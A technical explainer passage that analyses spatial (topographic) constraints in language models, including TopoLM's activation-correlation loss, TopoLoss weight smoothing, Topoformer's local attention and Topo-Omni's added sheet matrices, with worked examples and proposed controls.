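The task loss $TL$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. Rathi and colleagues chose a weight of 2.5 for the spatial loss after an extensive search. Lower values didn't produce enough spatial organisation, and higher ones harmed both prediction and the learning of meaningful representations.

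By a rough calculation, the spatial term is nearly three times as large as the task term at the start of training. Responses are then unrelated to position, so each layer's spatial loss should be about 0.5, and the weighted sum is $24 \times 2.5 \times 0.5 = 30$. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a task loss of about 10.8. However, the influence of each term depends on its gradient, not its size.

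The balance between the two losses at the end of training is less clear. Rathi and colleagues report a final task loss of about 3.1 and a final spatial loss of 0.108, "summed across layers". If 0.108 is the sum over 24 layers, similarity and inverse distance correlate at about 0.99 in the average layer, which would be a remarkably tight fit, and the weighted spatial term is only 0.27. If 0.108 is the average per layer, the correlation is about 0.78 and the weighted term is 6.5, still twice the task loss.

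The model has 16 attention heads per layer and, if it keeps GPT-2's vocabulary and proportions, about 129 million parameters. It trained on a random sample of 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in batches of 48 passages of 1,024 tokens. Training took five days on four 80 GB NVIDIA A100 GPUs and stopped once the loss on held-out text had risen three times in a row. The non-topographic control has $\alpha_k = 0$ and is otherwise identical.

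Since the correlations come from this text, neighbouring units respond similarly to ordinary educational prose. They may still respond differently to lists of isolated words, the format used in most experiments on nouns and verbs.

### A separate arrangement for each layer

Rathi and colleagues arrange the residual stream's coordinates differently in each layer instead of using one layout for all layers. They shuffle the positions independently, so two coordinates that are neighbours on one layer's sheet have only about a 1% chance of being neighbours on another's.

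A version of TopoLM trained without the shuffling shows why it is needed. The contrast between its responses to verbs and nouns had the same spatial pattern throughout the network. The model had reduced the spatial loss in every layer simply by forming one smooth map and passing it on.

The three-unit example shows why shuffling prevents this. Suppose the first layer's units are in the order 1, 2, 3, with correlations that give a loss of 0. If the second layer has the same order, it can copy the first layer's output and also have a loss of 0. If its order is 1, 3, 2, the same copy has a loss of 0.75. On a full-sized sheet, a copied map would look like random speckle and have a loss of about 0.5. To do better, each layer has to produce responses that are smooth in its own arrangement.

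Even with shuffling, clusters in different layers are not fully independent evidence. If an early layer adds a distinction between nouns and verbs to the residual stream, every later layer can express it again in its own arrangement of units.

The drawback is that TopoLM has 24 unconnected maps. A cluster at the edge of one map can't continue onto the next, and the distance between units in different layers is undefined. Rathi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the brain's language areas belong to one continuous cortex. They add that it limits simulations of electrical stimulation, because current spreading from an electrode would have to stop at the edge of a single layer's map. AlKhamissi and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier topographic models, arguing that separate maps can't represent how organisation changes from one stage of processing to the next, such as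 from sensory areas to higher ones.

The maps also show only part of what passes between layers, because each map shows a single layer's output, while the next layer takes the whole residual stream as input. If the stream is laid out on one layer's sheet, that layer's output forms a smooth pattern, but the shuffling scatters the other layers' outputs. The stream therefore need not be smooth in any arrangement.

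### What the formula does not constrain

AlKhamissi and colleagues note that the spatial loss alone gives no signal about what a model should compute. In TopoLM, that signal comes entirely from predicting text. The spatial formula only compares responses with distances within one layer, so it leaves several important properties of the network unconstrained. The points below are inferred from the formula, not from experiments.

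The loss does not determine where on the sheet a function is located. Rotating the sheet by a multiple of 90 degrees or reflecting it does not change the distances between units. Every trained map therefore has seven other versions with the same expected loss, and the random starting weights could lead to any of them. Moving a cluster to another part of the sheet also leaves the loss unchanged, provided that its new surroundings are equally smooth.

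Nor does the formula determine what the residual stream carries. Because correlation ignores scale, the smooth part of a layer's output can be large and easy to see while the part that later layers use is small and irregular. Take two neighbouring units with activations

$$a = 10s + u, \qquad b = 10s + v$$

where $s$ is a signal they share, $u$ and $v$ are private to each, and all three are unrelated and vary by the same amount. The two units correlate at $100/101$, or about 0.99, and on a map they look nearly identical. But a later unit that subtracts one from the other receives $u - v$, from which the shared signal has disappeared. A contrast map would mostly show the preferences of $s$, even if the model's predictions depended mainly on $u$ and $v$. Such an arrangement would be wasteful, since the normalisation before each layer shrinks small signals when large ones accompany them, so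 training may well avoid it. The spatial loss, though, does nothing to rule it out.

The same is true of the connections out of a cluster. Every later layer takes in all 784 coordinates, and no term in the loss depends on the weights it applies to them. A verb cluster that feeds a single cluster in the next layer could have the same spatial loss as one that feeds hundreds of scattered units across ten layers. This also limits the comparison with wiring in the brain. Smoothness within a sheet could stand in for short connections between neighbours on that sheet, but TopoLM has no such connections, because information passes only from one layer to the next. The formula also has no distances between layers that could be shortened.

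Finally, the loss does not prevent the problem that led Lu and colleagues to smooth weights in their vision model: neighbouring units can respond alike while having quite different incoming weights. For an MLP, the correlation between two output units depends on their rows of weights, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$, and on the covariance matrix $C$ of the hidden units:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i^\top C\,\mathbf{w}_j}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_i^\top C\,\mathbf{w}_i}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_j^\top C\,\mathbf{w}_j}}$$

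Two neighbours can therefore correlate perfectly without sharing any inputs, if each depends on a different hidden unit and the two hidden units always activate together. The neighbours would stop behaving alike on any text that activated only one of the hidden units, or if someone disabled one of those hidden units.

Truong and Hasson trained small image classifiers with an 11 by 11 sheet of units, encouraging similar activations between immediate neighbours in some networks and similar incoming weights in others. The networks with similar weights kept more of their accuracy when the researchers added noise to the weights, and they also placed units with similar activations closer together. The networks only classified handwritten digits or ten kinds of object, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to consider smoothing the weights themselves.

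## Weight smoothing in TopoNets and local connections in Topoformer

Deb and colleagues train TopoNets with TopoLoss, which smooths weights and does not use activations. Topoformer's layout comes from limits on which units inside an attention layer can interact, with no smoothness loss. Binhuraib and colleagues presented Topoformer at an ICLR workshop in 2024, before TopoLM or TopoNets appeared, and published a fuller paper in 2025.

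### How TopoLoss works

Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds one output unit's incoming weights. Deb and colleagues arrange these rows in a rectangular sheet $h$ units high and $w$ units wide, so each point on the sheet holds one unit's weights. They make $h$ and $w$ as nearly equal as they can, so that fewer units sit at the edges, where units have fewer neighbours. In GPT-Neo-125M, the first matrix of each MLP maps 768 inputs to 3,072 hidden units, so its sheet is 48 by 64, with 768 weights at each point.

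The same array is also a stack of 768 maps. Each map belongs to one input and shows how strongly every unit on the sheet weights that input. TopoLoss blurs each map by shrinking it by a factor of 3 in both directions and then enlarging it to its original size. This removes most of the differences between units that are only a step or two apart, and keeps broader patterns. The loss is the negative of the average cosine similarity between each map $\mathbf{m}_i$ and its blurred copy $\tilde{\mathbf{m}}_i$:

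$$L_{\text{topo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos(\mathbf{m}_i, \tilde{\mathbf{m}}_i), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{m}, \tilde{\mathbf{m}}) = \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{m}}}{|\mathbf{m}|\,|\tilde{\mathbf{m}}|}$$

Training minimises the ordinary task loss plus $\tau L_{\text{topo}}$.

The paper doesn't define $N$, but its wording suggests one term per map, so $N$ would be 768 here. If blurring doesn't change a map, its cosine is 1, so the lowest possible loss is −1.

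Nine units in a 3-by-3 block are enough to show how this pulls neighbours together. Suppose that eight of them give a certain input a weight of 1, while the unit in the centre gives it −1. Shrinking the block by a factor of 3 replaces it with its average, 7/9 or 0.78, and enlarging it puts 0.78 in all nine places. (This assumes plain averaging and copying. Smoother interpolation would blend adjacent blocks as well.) The cosine between the original block and the blurred one is

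$$\frac{7 \times 0.78}{3 \times 2.33} = 0.78$$

Changing only the centre weight gives these values:

| Centre weight | Cosine | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.78 | −0.78 |
| 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The loss is lowest when the centre unit's weight matches its neighbours' weights, and it rises again if the weight overshoots them. At the starting point, the gradient on the centre weight is eight times as large as the gradient on any neighbour's weight, so training mostly moves the centre weight towards the others. The same happens for all 768 inputs, so the unit's whole weight vector moves towards those of its neighbours.

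The cosine also depends on how the weights are arranged. For example, a strip of 3 by 6 units might have nine weights of 1 and nine of −1. If all the 1s are on the left, each block is uniform, so blurring changes nothing and the cosine is 1. If the same weights form a checkerboard, the two blocks average 1/9 and −1/9, and the cosine drops to 0.11. Independent random weights, like those at the start of training, give about 0.33.

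This calculation uses no text. In the example on the software's PyPI page, *TopoLoss*, the function that computes the loss takes only the model as input. TopoLM's loss needs a batch of activations to compare units.

Deb and colleagues compare the blurring to synaptic pruning, in which a young brain forms too many connections and then removes the less useful ones. The analogy is loose because, as they point out, TopoLoss removes no weights. Pruning in the brain also depends on neural activity, which TopoLoss doesn't measure.

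TopoLoss also differs from TopoLM's loss in treating a sheet of units with identical weights as perfectly smooth, with a score of −1, although such a layer would be almost useless. TopoLM's loss rewards similarity that declines with distance, so making all units equally similar does not improve it. In a TopoNet, only the task loss keeps distant units different. Deb and colleagues therefore expect a very high $\tau$ to harm learning, and give a sheet with a single cluster as the extreme case.

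### TopoLoss in language models

Deb and colleagues trained nine language models of about 125 million parameters. Five used the architecture of GPT-Neo-125M, an open model from EleutherAI, and trained on Wikipedia. They included a control and four models with $\tau$ set to 1, 5, 10 and 50. The other four used NanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact code for training models like GPT-2, and included a control and three models with $\tau$ set to 0.5, 1 and 50. The NanoGPT models are better suited to comparing the method with TopoLM because they trained on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the same source and amount that Rathi and colleagues used.

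A $\tau$ of 50 is a strong constraint. If the total loss averages TopoLoss over layers, the software's default, going from random to perfectly smooth weights would lower the total by about 33, compared with only about 8 from learning to predict text. But as with TopoLM, the balance between the two terms in practice depends on their gradients.

The researchers applied TopoLoss to the first MLP matrix in every block, $W_1$ (c_fc in the code). They chose it because they see MLPs as storing lasting knowledge and attention patterns as transient. This view is based on work by Mor Geva and colleagues, who described MLPs as key-value memories. In their account, each row of $W_1$ is a key that matches some pattern in a token's vector. When the key matches, the layer adds the corresponding column of $W_2$, the value, to the residual stream.

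The contrast here is between the MLP's weights and attention's activations. But the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are as permanent as $W_1$, and an MLP's activations change with every input, just as attention patterns do. Deb and colleagues also liken this stored knowledge to the human language system, but the standard localizer for that system compares sentences with non-words, which doesn't test knowledge about the world. A better reason for choosing $W_1$ is that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so hidden units have natural axes to lay out, unlike queries and keys in ordinary attention.

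Smoothing $W_1$ leaves $W_2$ unconstrained. Two neighbouring units may activate on the same text but add unrelated vectors to the residual stream, so a cluster of units that respond similarly does not necessarily have a common effect. Deb and colleagues smoothed the second matrix of each MLP instead of the first in their vision transformer, with a $\tau$ of 10.

Although the loss acts on weights, the researchers measured its success on activations. They ran the GPT-Neo models on 100,000 samples from BookCorpus, correlated every pair of units within each smoothed layer, and plotted the correlations against the distance between units on the sheet. Their smoothness score is the highest correlation on that curve minus the lowest. Across the language models, higher smoothness went with lower effective dimensionality (a correlation of −0.96), as it had in the vision models.

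### Spatial querying

The dot product in ordinary attention multiplies the first query unit by the first key unit, the second by the second, and so on, and the order of the pairs makes no difference. Binhuraib and colleagues arrange the queries and keys on square grids and multiply each key unit by the sum of a pool of nearby query units. In matrix form, they replace $QK^\top$ with $QMK^\top$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QMK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W^O$$

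Each column of $M$ corresponds to one key unit and has a 1 for every query unit in that key unit's pool and a 0 for all others. $M$ is fixed, so training doesn't change the pools.

Their smallest example has three units, with each key unit multiplying a pool of two queries:

$$\mathbf{q}M\mathbf{k}^\top = (q_1+q_2)\,k_1 + (q_2+q_3)\,k_2 + (q_1+q_3)\,k_3$$

If $q_1$ is 1 and $q_2$ is −1, they cancel in the first pool. On a large grid, adjacent units share most of their pools, so a pattern that alternates from one query unit to the next has almost no effect on attention, while a pattern that changes gradually remains after summing.

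The gradients have the same property. The derivative of the score with respect to $q_1$ is $k_1 + k_3$, the sum of the keys whose pools contain $q_1$. Adjacent query units on a large grid belong to nearly the same pools, so training pushes them in nearly the same direction. The gradient for each key unit is a sum of nearby queries, so the keys become smooth as well.

Pooling also removes most of the freedom to rotate queries and keys. If a rotation $R$ maps $\mathbf{q}$ to $\mathbf{q}R^\top$ and $\mathbf{k}$ to $\mathbf{k}R^\top$, the score becomes $\mathbf{q}R^\top MR\,\mathbf{k}^\top$. This equals the original score only for rotations that leave $M$ unchanged, such as turning the whole grid by 90 degrees. A unit's position thus affects the computation itself, not only a term in the training loss.

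This need not stop the model from computing any pattern of attention. The matrix in the three-unit example has an inverse, so queries multiplied by $M^{-1}$ would give the scores of ordinary attention. Uneven patterns would require large, opposing query values, which are harder to learn. As the pools grow, however, they lose information. When every pool covers the whole sheet, the score is the sum of the query's values times the sum of the key's values, so each token's query and key are each reduced to a single number.

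Binhuraib and colleagues varied the pool size in small models and found, as expected, that larger pools reduced accuracy. Pool size accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Larger pools also produced weaker maps, so strengthening the spatial constraint did not make the layout clearer.

Topoformer uses a single attention head in each layer. With several heads, $M$ would not relate the positions of units in different heads, so each layer would have several unrelated maps. A single head gives one map but limits each layer to one attention pattern per token, which slightly lowers benchmark scores even without a spatial constraint.

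### Spatial reweighting

Spatial querying affects the values only indirectly, because $M$ appears only in the scores. To lay out the values and the attention layer's outputs, Binhuraib and colleagues changed $W^O$, the matrix that turns the weighted sum of values into the layer's output. In their version, $W^O_{\text{local}}$, each output unit receives input only from value units within a circle around its own position, instead of from every value unit as in an ordinary transformer.

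In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that they needed large positive weights as well as local connections, so they multiplied standard random starting weights by 10 and removed the minus signs. They compare this to the excitatory neurons that carry most signals between areas of cortex. Blauch and colleagues likewise needed excitatory connections to get clear clusters in the ITN.

To see why the signs matter, suppose that two output units receive the same values, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With random weights of mixed sign, the contributions cancel on average and the expected correlation between the outputs is 0. With positive weights, it is about 0.64 if the original weights were normally distributed and 0.75 if they were uniformly distributed. The correlation falls in proportion to the share of inputs that the two units have in common, which shrinks with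 distance. The layer's outputs are therefore smooth before training, so their smoothness alone is not evidence of learned organisation. During training, the local connections also send similar gradients back to neighbouring value units, which can make those units smooth too.

### One-layer sentiment models

Binhuraib and colleagues first tested both changes on single-layer transformers trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The queries, keys, values and outputs each had 400 units on a 20-by-20 sheet. Topoformer-SQ used only spatial querying, and Topoformer-SQR added reweighting.

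| Model | Accuracy | Topographic parts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.83 | None |
| Topoformer-SQ | 0.81 | Queries and keys |
| Topoformer-SQR | 0.75 | Queries, keys, values and outputs |

The researchers compared each unit's responses to positive and negative reviews. In Topoformer-SQ, units with the same preference were close together among the queries and keys, but not among the values or outputs. A principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which activations vary, gave the same division without using the review labels. The first two components formed smooth patterns across the query and key sheets, and the second closely matched the map of preferences. Adding spatial reweighting produced clear maps in the values and outputs as well.

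On a task where guessing gives 0.50, the control scored 0.83 and Topoformer-SQR scored 0.75, losing about a quarter of the control's advantage over guessing. Binhuraib and colleagues describe Topoformer-SQR's accuracy as slightly lower than Topoformer-SQ's. Most of the drop from the control came with spatial reweighting. Larger query pools can't explain it, because Topoformer-SQR used a width setting of 0.1 and Topoformer-SQ used 0.3, and smaller pools improved accuracy. The size of the circles in $W^O_{\text{local}}$ made no measurable difference either. The large positive starting weights may be responsible, since Topoformer-SQR trained less stably and needed larger batches, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

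They then built Topoformer-BERT, a 16-layer model that learns to fill in missing words. Every part showed some organisation, which was again strongest in the queries and keys and weakest in the values.

Deb and colleagues report that most of their TopoNets are smoother than Topoformer, even in the parts of attention that Topoformer arranges spatially. It isn't clear which Topoformer they mean. They describe it as a BERT model trained on IMDB, but Binhuraib and colleagues used IMDB for the one-layer models and trained Topoformer-BERT on books and Wikipedia.

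### What each constraint guarantees

Similar incoming weights have an advantage over correlated activations, because they limit how differently two units can respond to any input at all. If units $a$ and $b$ have incoming weights $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$, then for every input $\mathbf{x}$

$$|\mathbf{w}_a\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}_b\cdot\mathbf{x}| \;\le\; \|\mathbf{w}_a-\mathbf{w}_b\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|$$

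The closer the weights of two neighbouring units are, the less their responses can differ, whether the input is an encyclopaedia article, a list of isolated verbs or computer code. A correlation between their responses doesn't guarantee similarity on text other than the text used to measure it. However, TopoLoss doesn't cover biases, so neighbours with identical weights can still need different amounts of input before they activate.

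| | TopoLM | TopoNets | Topoformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units on the sheet | Outputs of attention layers and MLPs | Hidden units of MLPs | Queries, keys, values and attention outputs |
| What the method constrains | Correlations between activations | Incoming weights | Which units can interact |
| Role of training text in the constraint | Supplies the correlations | None | None |
| Where neighbours can still differ | Incoming and outgoing weights | Biases and outgoing weights | Weights on the inputs they share |

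No study has compared the three methods in otherwise identical language models. The nearest evidence comes from vision models. In *Beyond topography* (2026), Truong and Hasson extended their comparison of activation similarity and weight similarity to a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. They added a 16-by-16 sheet of units before the classifier of a trained network, then trained the whole network further on 100 categories of photographs. Accuracy was almost the same for every version, between 88.9% and 89.3%.

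Truong and Hasson measured the smoothness of the sheets with Moran's I, a statistic from −1 to 1 that rises as neighbouring values on a map become more alike. It was near 0 for the control, between 0.2 and 0.3 with activation similarity, and 0.40 or 0.72 with weight similarity, depending on the strength of the loss. Strongly correlated units were close together with weight similarity, whereas with activation similarity almost all units were strongly correlated, wherever they were on the sheet.

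The networks trained for activation similarity met that objective through a signal that the units shared and that varied from photograph to photograph, while smaller differences between units carried the information about categories. Their effective dimensionality was only about 1, compared with 53 for the control, which would normally mean that all the units carried the same information. But when Truong and Hasson rescaled the activations for each photograph to the same overall size, it rose to 49 with the weaker loss and 44 with the stronger one. In a pilot test, removing the shared signal lowered accuracy by only about 2%. With weight similarity, effective dimensionality fell to 38 or 21, and rescaling hardly changed it, so the network had compressed its representation.

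This is an actual example of a problem that TopoLM's formula also doesn't rule out, in which a large shared signal makes neighbouring units look alike while smaller signals private to each unit do most of the computation. TopoLM is less vulnerable to this particular shortcut. Truong and Hasson's activation loss requires only that immediate neighbours correlate, so one signal shared equally by the whole sheet satisfies it completely. Such a signal would not improve TopoLM's loss, though one that varied gradually across the sheet still could.

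The good result for weight similarity may not fully apply to TopoNets either. Truong and Hasson penalised the straight-line distance between neighbouring units' weights, and they caution that other measures of weight similarity may behave differently. TopoLoss uses the cosine between a map and its blurred copy, and the TopoNets language models smooth a hidden layer in every block rather than one layer near the end.

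Unlike either loss, Topoformer's local connectivity guarantees that an output unit in $W^O_{\text{local}}$ receives no input from distant value units, whatever the model learns. Disabling a patch of values therefore directly changes only the outputs near that patch. However, those outputs then join the residual stream, and the next MLP receives all of its coordinates through fully connected weights, so the damage can spread across the entire sheet.

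## Adding a sheet to a pretrained model

The TopoLM, TopoNets and Topoformer language models were trained from scratch with the spatial constraint in place. Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi and colleagues released in June 2026, instead adds a sheet to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model with about 3 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) designed the Qwen2.5-Omni series to take in text, images, audio and video and to respond in text and speech.

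### One sheet for a hundred blocks

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has a vision encoder and an audio encoder, each with 32 transformer blocks, and a 36-block language model that combines their outputs with any text and produces the response. After each of these 100 blocks, AlKhamissi and colleagues insert a square matrix $W$ that maps a token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ onto a sheet with one unit per vector entry, $\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$. The next block takes input in the original coordinates, so a second matrix, the pseudo-inverse $W^+$, maps $\mathbf{z}$ back. $W^+$ equals the inverse $W^{-1}$ when $W$ is invertible and is the closest substitute otherwise.

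The two matrices replace the direct connection between blocks, so everything one block passes to the next goes through the sheet. TopoLM's sheets, by contrast, hold only what each layer adds to the residual stream.

Training starts with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each entry. On a sheet of 2,000 units, this noise changes a vector's length by at most about 9%, so the sheet's initial values are close to the model's own coordinates.

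Each block's units form a rectangle. AlKhamissi and colleagues join the rectangles in order of depth to make one long sheet for each part of the model, then put the vision and audio sheets side by side with the language sheet above them. Because they chose where language sits relative to vision, only the layout within each part and across the borders can be a finding.

Rathi and colleagues shuffled positions in TopoLM to prevent maps from being copied between layers. Joining the blocks brings this copying back. Topo-Omni has no shuffling, and every $W$ starts near the identity, so a preference for faces could appear in successive blocks just because the residual stream carries the same signal forward.

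### Training on the model's own captions

The spatial loss uses TopoLM's formula, with distances measured on the joined sheet. Before computing correlations, AlKhamissi and colleagues average each unit's activity over two-second windows, the interval between brain images in their fMRI comparison data. The loss therefore compares fairly slow changes, so two units that respond to different words within the same two seconds of speech could count as alike.

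Each training step uses 100 random neighbourhoods, an average of one per block, whereas TopoLM uses five per layer. A neighbourhood can cross the border between two blocks or between two parts of the model, so the loss can also bring together, say, vision and language units that respond to the same content. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 20\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}}$$

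The training data are 4,364 videos from the Koala-36M collection. The unmodified Qwen model first captioned each video in answer to a question such as "What action is taking place?", and the task loss measures how well Topo-Omni predicts that caption. Training a model on its own earlier outputs, known as self-distillation, keeps its behaviour close to the original, and the task loss is probably low from the start. If the original coordinates have no spatial order, the weighted spatial loss starts at about $20 \times 0.5 = 10$, so it makes up most of the total loss.

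This is far less data than TopoLM needed, and the resulting topographic model can answer questions about a video and scores about the same as the original on benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect the method to work on any multimodal foundation model, but they list several limitations. A few thousand videos is a small training set for a model of this size, and it is unknown how the spatial loss would behave with much more data. The captions tie the layout to one model's behaviour, so training from scratch might produce a different layout. The sheet has no hemispheres, folds or long-range fibres, and it doesn't reproduce the relative positions of the brain's functional areas. They computed the loss on video and sound, so it shaped the model's responses to written text less directly, and clustering improved less in the tests for language areas, which used written text.

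### How much a change of basis can do

Any invertible matrix $W$ satisfies $W^{-1}W\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}$, so every block receives the same vector it would have received without the sheet, apart from rounding errors. Multiplying by $W$ only changes the basis in which the vector is written. This construction has several consequences that AlKhamissi and colleagues don't spell out.

The task loss has no influence on $W$ because changing $W$ can't change the captions. The gradient for $W$ comes entirely from the spatial loss.

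A residual stream with just two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, shows what $W$ can do. Suppose that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The units on the sheet are $z_1 = 2h_1 + h_2$ and $z_2 = h_1 + 2h_2$. They correlate at 0.8 because each contains both coordinates. The vector $(1, 0)$ becomes $(2, 1)$ on the sheet, and $W^{-1}$ turns it back into $(1, 0)$, so the network computes what it did before. Effective dimensionality measured on the sheet still drops from 2 to 1.22, so a lower value there doesn't show that the network has compressed anything.

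In a full-sized block, a change of basis could in principle meet the spatial loss completely. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of $\mathbf{h}$ over the training videos. The sheet's covariance matrix is then $WCW^\top$. If $C$ has an inverse, choosing

$$W = \Sigma^{1/2}C^{-1/2}$$

turns the sheet's covariance into any full-rank covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that one likes. One possible $\Sigma$ gives every unit a variance of 1 and every pair a correlation of $\varepsilon d_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the pair's inverse distance and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Similarity then falls off with distance exactly as the loss requires, so the loss within that block is 0, and none of the original model's weights have changed. Whether a short training run gets near this solution is a separate question.

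The same trick has a limit at the borders between blocks. If no weighted sum of one block's coordinates correlates above 0.3 with any weighted sum of its neighbour's, no choice of $W$ for the two blocks can make a pair of units across that border correlate above 0.3. This probably doesn't matter much for blocks in the same part of the model, which share a residual stream and so are likely to be closely related, but it could matter at a border between vision and audio blocks.

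Unlike a rotation, $W$ can also stretch and squeeze. It could shrink an important signal to a hundredth of its size on the sheet, and $W^{-1}$ would restore it before the next block. A map may therefore show very little of what later blocks use, and the normalisation steps do not discourage this as they do in TopoLM. Restricting $W$ to rotations would prevent this. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced a method that uses a learned rotation to find meaningful directions in a network, gives the same reason for keeping its matrix orthogonal.

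This all concerns only $W$. AlKhamissi and colleagues also fine-tuned the backbone (the original Qwen weights), and the gradient of the spatial loss reaches those weights through $W$. Some of the layout may therefore come from changes in what the model computes.

### Zeroing a patch removes a subspace

To disable a patch, multiply $\mathbf{z}$ by a diagonal matrix $D$ that has a 0 for every unit in the patch and a 1 for every other unit. The next block then receives

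$$\mathbf{h}' = W^{-1}DW\mathbf{h}$$

In the two-coordinate example, zeroing unit 2 gives

$$W^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This deletes the direction $(-1, 2)$, a multiple of the second column of $W^{-1}$, rather than $h_1$ or $h_2$. It sends any vector along that direction to zero and leaves any vector along the first column, $(2, -1)$, unchanged. More generally, zeroing $k$ units removes a $k$-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, spanned by the matching columns of $W^{-1}$. Setting the units to their average activity instead would add a constant vector but still remove all variation within that subspace.

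In Topo-Omni, the whole residual stream passes through the sheet, so no copy of the deleted part can bypass it. Zeroing a cluster in TopoLM removes only one layer's contribution and leaves what earlier layers added. Later blocks in Topo-Omni may still be able to rebuild the missing information from the remaining directions.

Zeroing can also have side effects. In the example, the vector $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1.33, -0.67)$, which is about 49% longer. The two units normally rise and fall together, so silencing just one creates a difference that the next block rarely encounters. The same mismatch could arise along the edge of a zeroed patch. With a rotation, zeroing units can only shorten the vector. Some of the damage from an ablation in Topo-Omni could therefore come from unusual inputs rather than from the loss of a capability. (The researchers' own interventions shift the activity of chosen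 units instead of zeroing them.)

Engineers already delete subspaces to make models smaller. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotated a transformer's residual stream so that its least active directions lined up with single coordinates, adjusted the weights to match, and then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks.

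The damage from pruning depends on which directions are removed, not only on how many. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) chose which directions to prune based on both how active they were and how sensitive the model's output was to them. On Llama 3.2 3B with 30% pruning, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.8 to 30.1 with their method and to 57.2 with SliceGPT's. Topo-Omni's spatial loss uses only correlations between activations, so a patch's size doesn't show how much the model depends on it.

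Unlike sorting the units of an ordinary model, applying a general $W$ can change the effect of disabling a unit, because each unit on the sheet is a new mixture of the old coordinates. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, show how much the choice of mixture can matter. They left the weights of GPT-2 small unchanged, trained only a rotation of its activations, and divided the rotated coordinates into groups. They then swapped one group's activations between two inputs that differed in a single known respect, such as the preceding word, and measured how far the effect was concentrated in one group. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean almost entirely in one group, the learned rotation averaged 0.71, while both the original coordinates and a random rotation averaged 0.21.

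The model was the same in every case, so a capability can look scattered in one basis and localized in another. A clean result from disabling a patch of Topo-Omni therefore wouldn't show that spatial training had reorganised the computation.

### Separating layout from computation

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Topo-Omni with a control fine-tuned on the same videos without the spatial loss or the added matrices. The control had about as many selective units, with similar selectivity, but they were scattered across the sheet. So the spatial loss produces the clusters. The comparison doesn't show whether it does so through $W$ or through the backbone, because the control has neither the matrices nor a spatial loss acting on the original weights.

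A model's internal workings can change considerably without affecting its benchmark scores, so similar scores don't show that adding a sheet left those workings unchanged. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained some small 12-layer language models under pressure to keep each layer's output close to a next-token prediction. They scored as well as ordinary models on three standard measures, although the effective dimensionality of their earlier layers had dropped from about 25 to 14.

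Two further versions of Topo-Omni would separate the explanations:

| Version | Spatial loss | $W$ | Original weights | Trained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topo-Omni | Yes | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Existing control | No | Absent | Trained | Yes |
| Frozen backbone | Yes | Trained | Frozen | No |
| No added matrices | Yes | Absent | Trained | No |

The frozen-backbone version is the more important one. If its clusters were as strong as Topo-Omni's, a change of basis would be enough to explain the layout, but if they were much weaker, the backbone must have contributed. The version without added matrices would show how much layout the original weights can produce alone.

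Training a matrix on a frozen model is routine. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), for example, froze a model's weights and trained a rotation matrix on 1,024 pairs of arithmetic problems to look for the subspace that holds the carried digit.

Because Topo-Omni's weights are public, one could also run a test that needs no training, by applying its trained matrices to the activations of the original Qwen model. If the clusters largely remained, most of the layout would be in the matrices. If the clusters broke up, fine-tuning must have changed the activations in ways that the layout depends on.

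## Tests for clusters using linguistic contrasts

Researchers look for meaningful clusters in a topographic language model by running text through it, computing each unit's selectivity for a contrast, and plotting the results on the sheet. This needs no brain data. But training has already made the sheet smooth, so a map of almost any contrast will look patchy.

### Measuring how clustered a map is

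Moran's I measures how similar neighbouring values on a map are. If $x_i$ is the value at position $i$, such as a unit's t-value, and $\bar x$ is the average over the map, then

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ij}$. Rathi and colleagues count all eight surrounding units as neighbours.

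Take four units in a line with values +1, +1, −1, −1. The average is 0, and there are three neighbouring pairs, each counted in both directions, so $W = 6$. The products for the pairs are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 2 when counted twice. The squared values add up to 4, so

$$I = \frac{4}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{4} = 0.33$$

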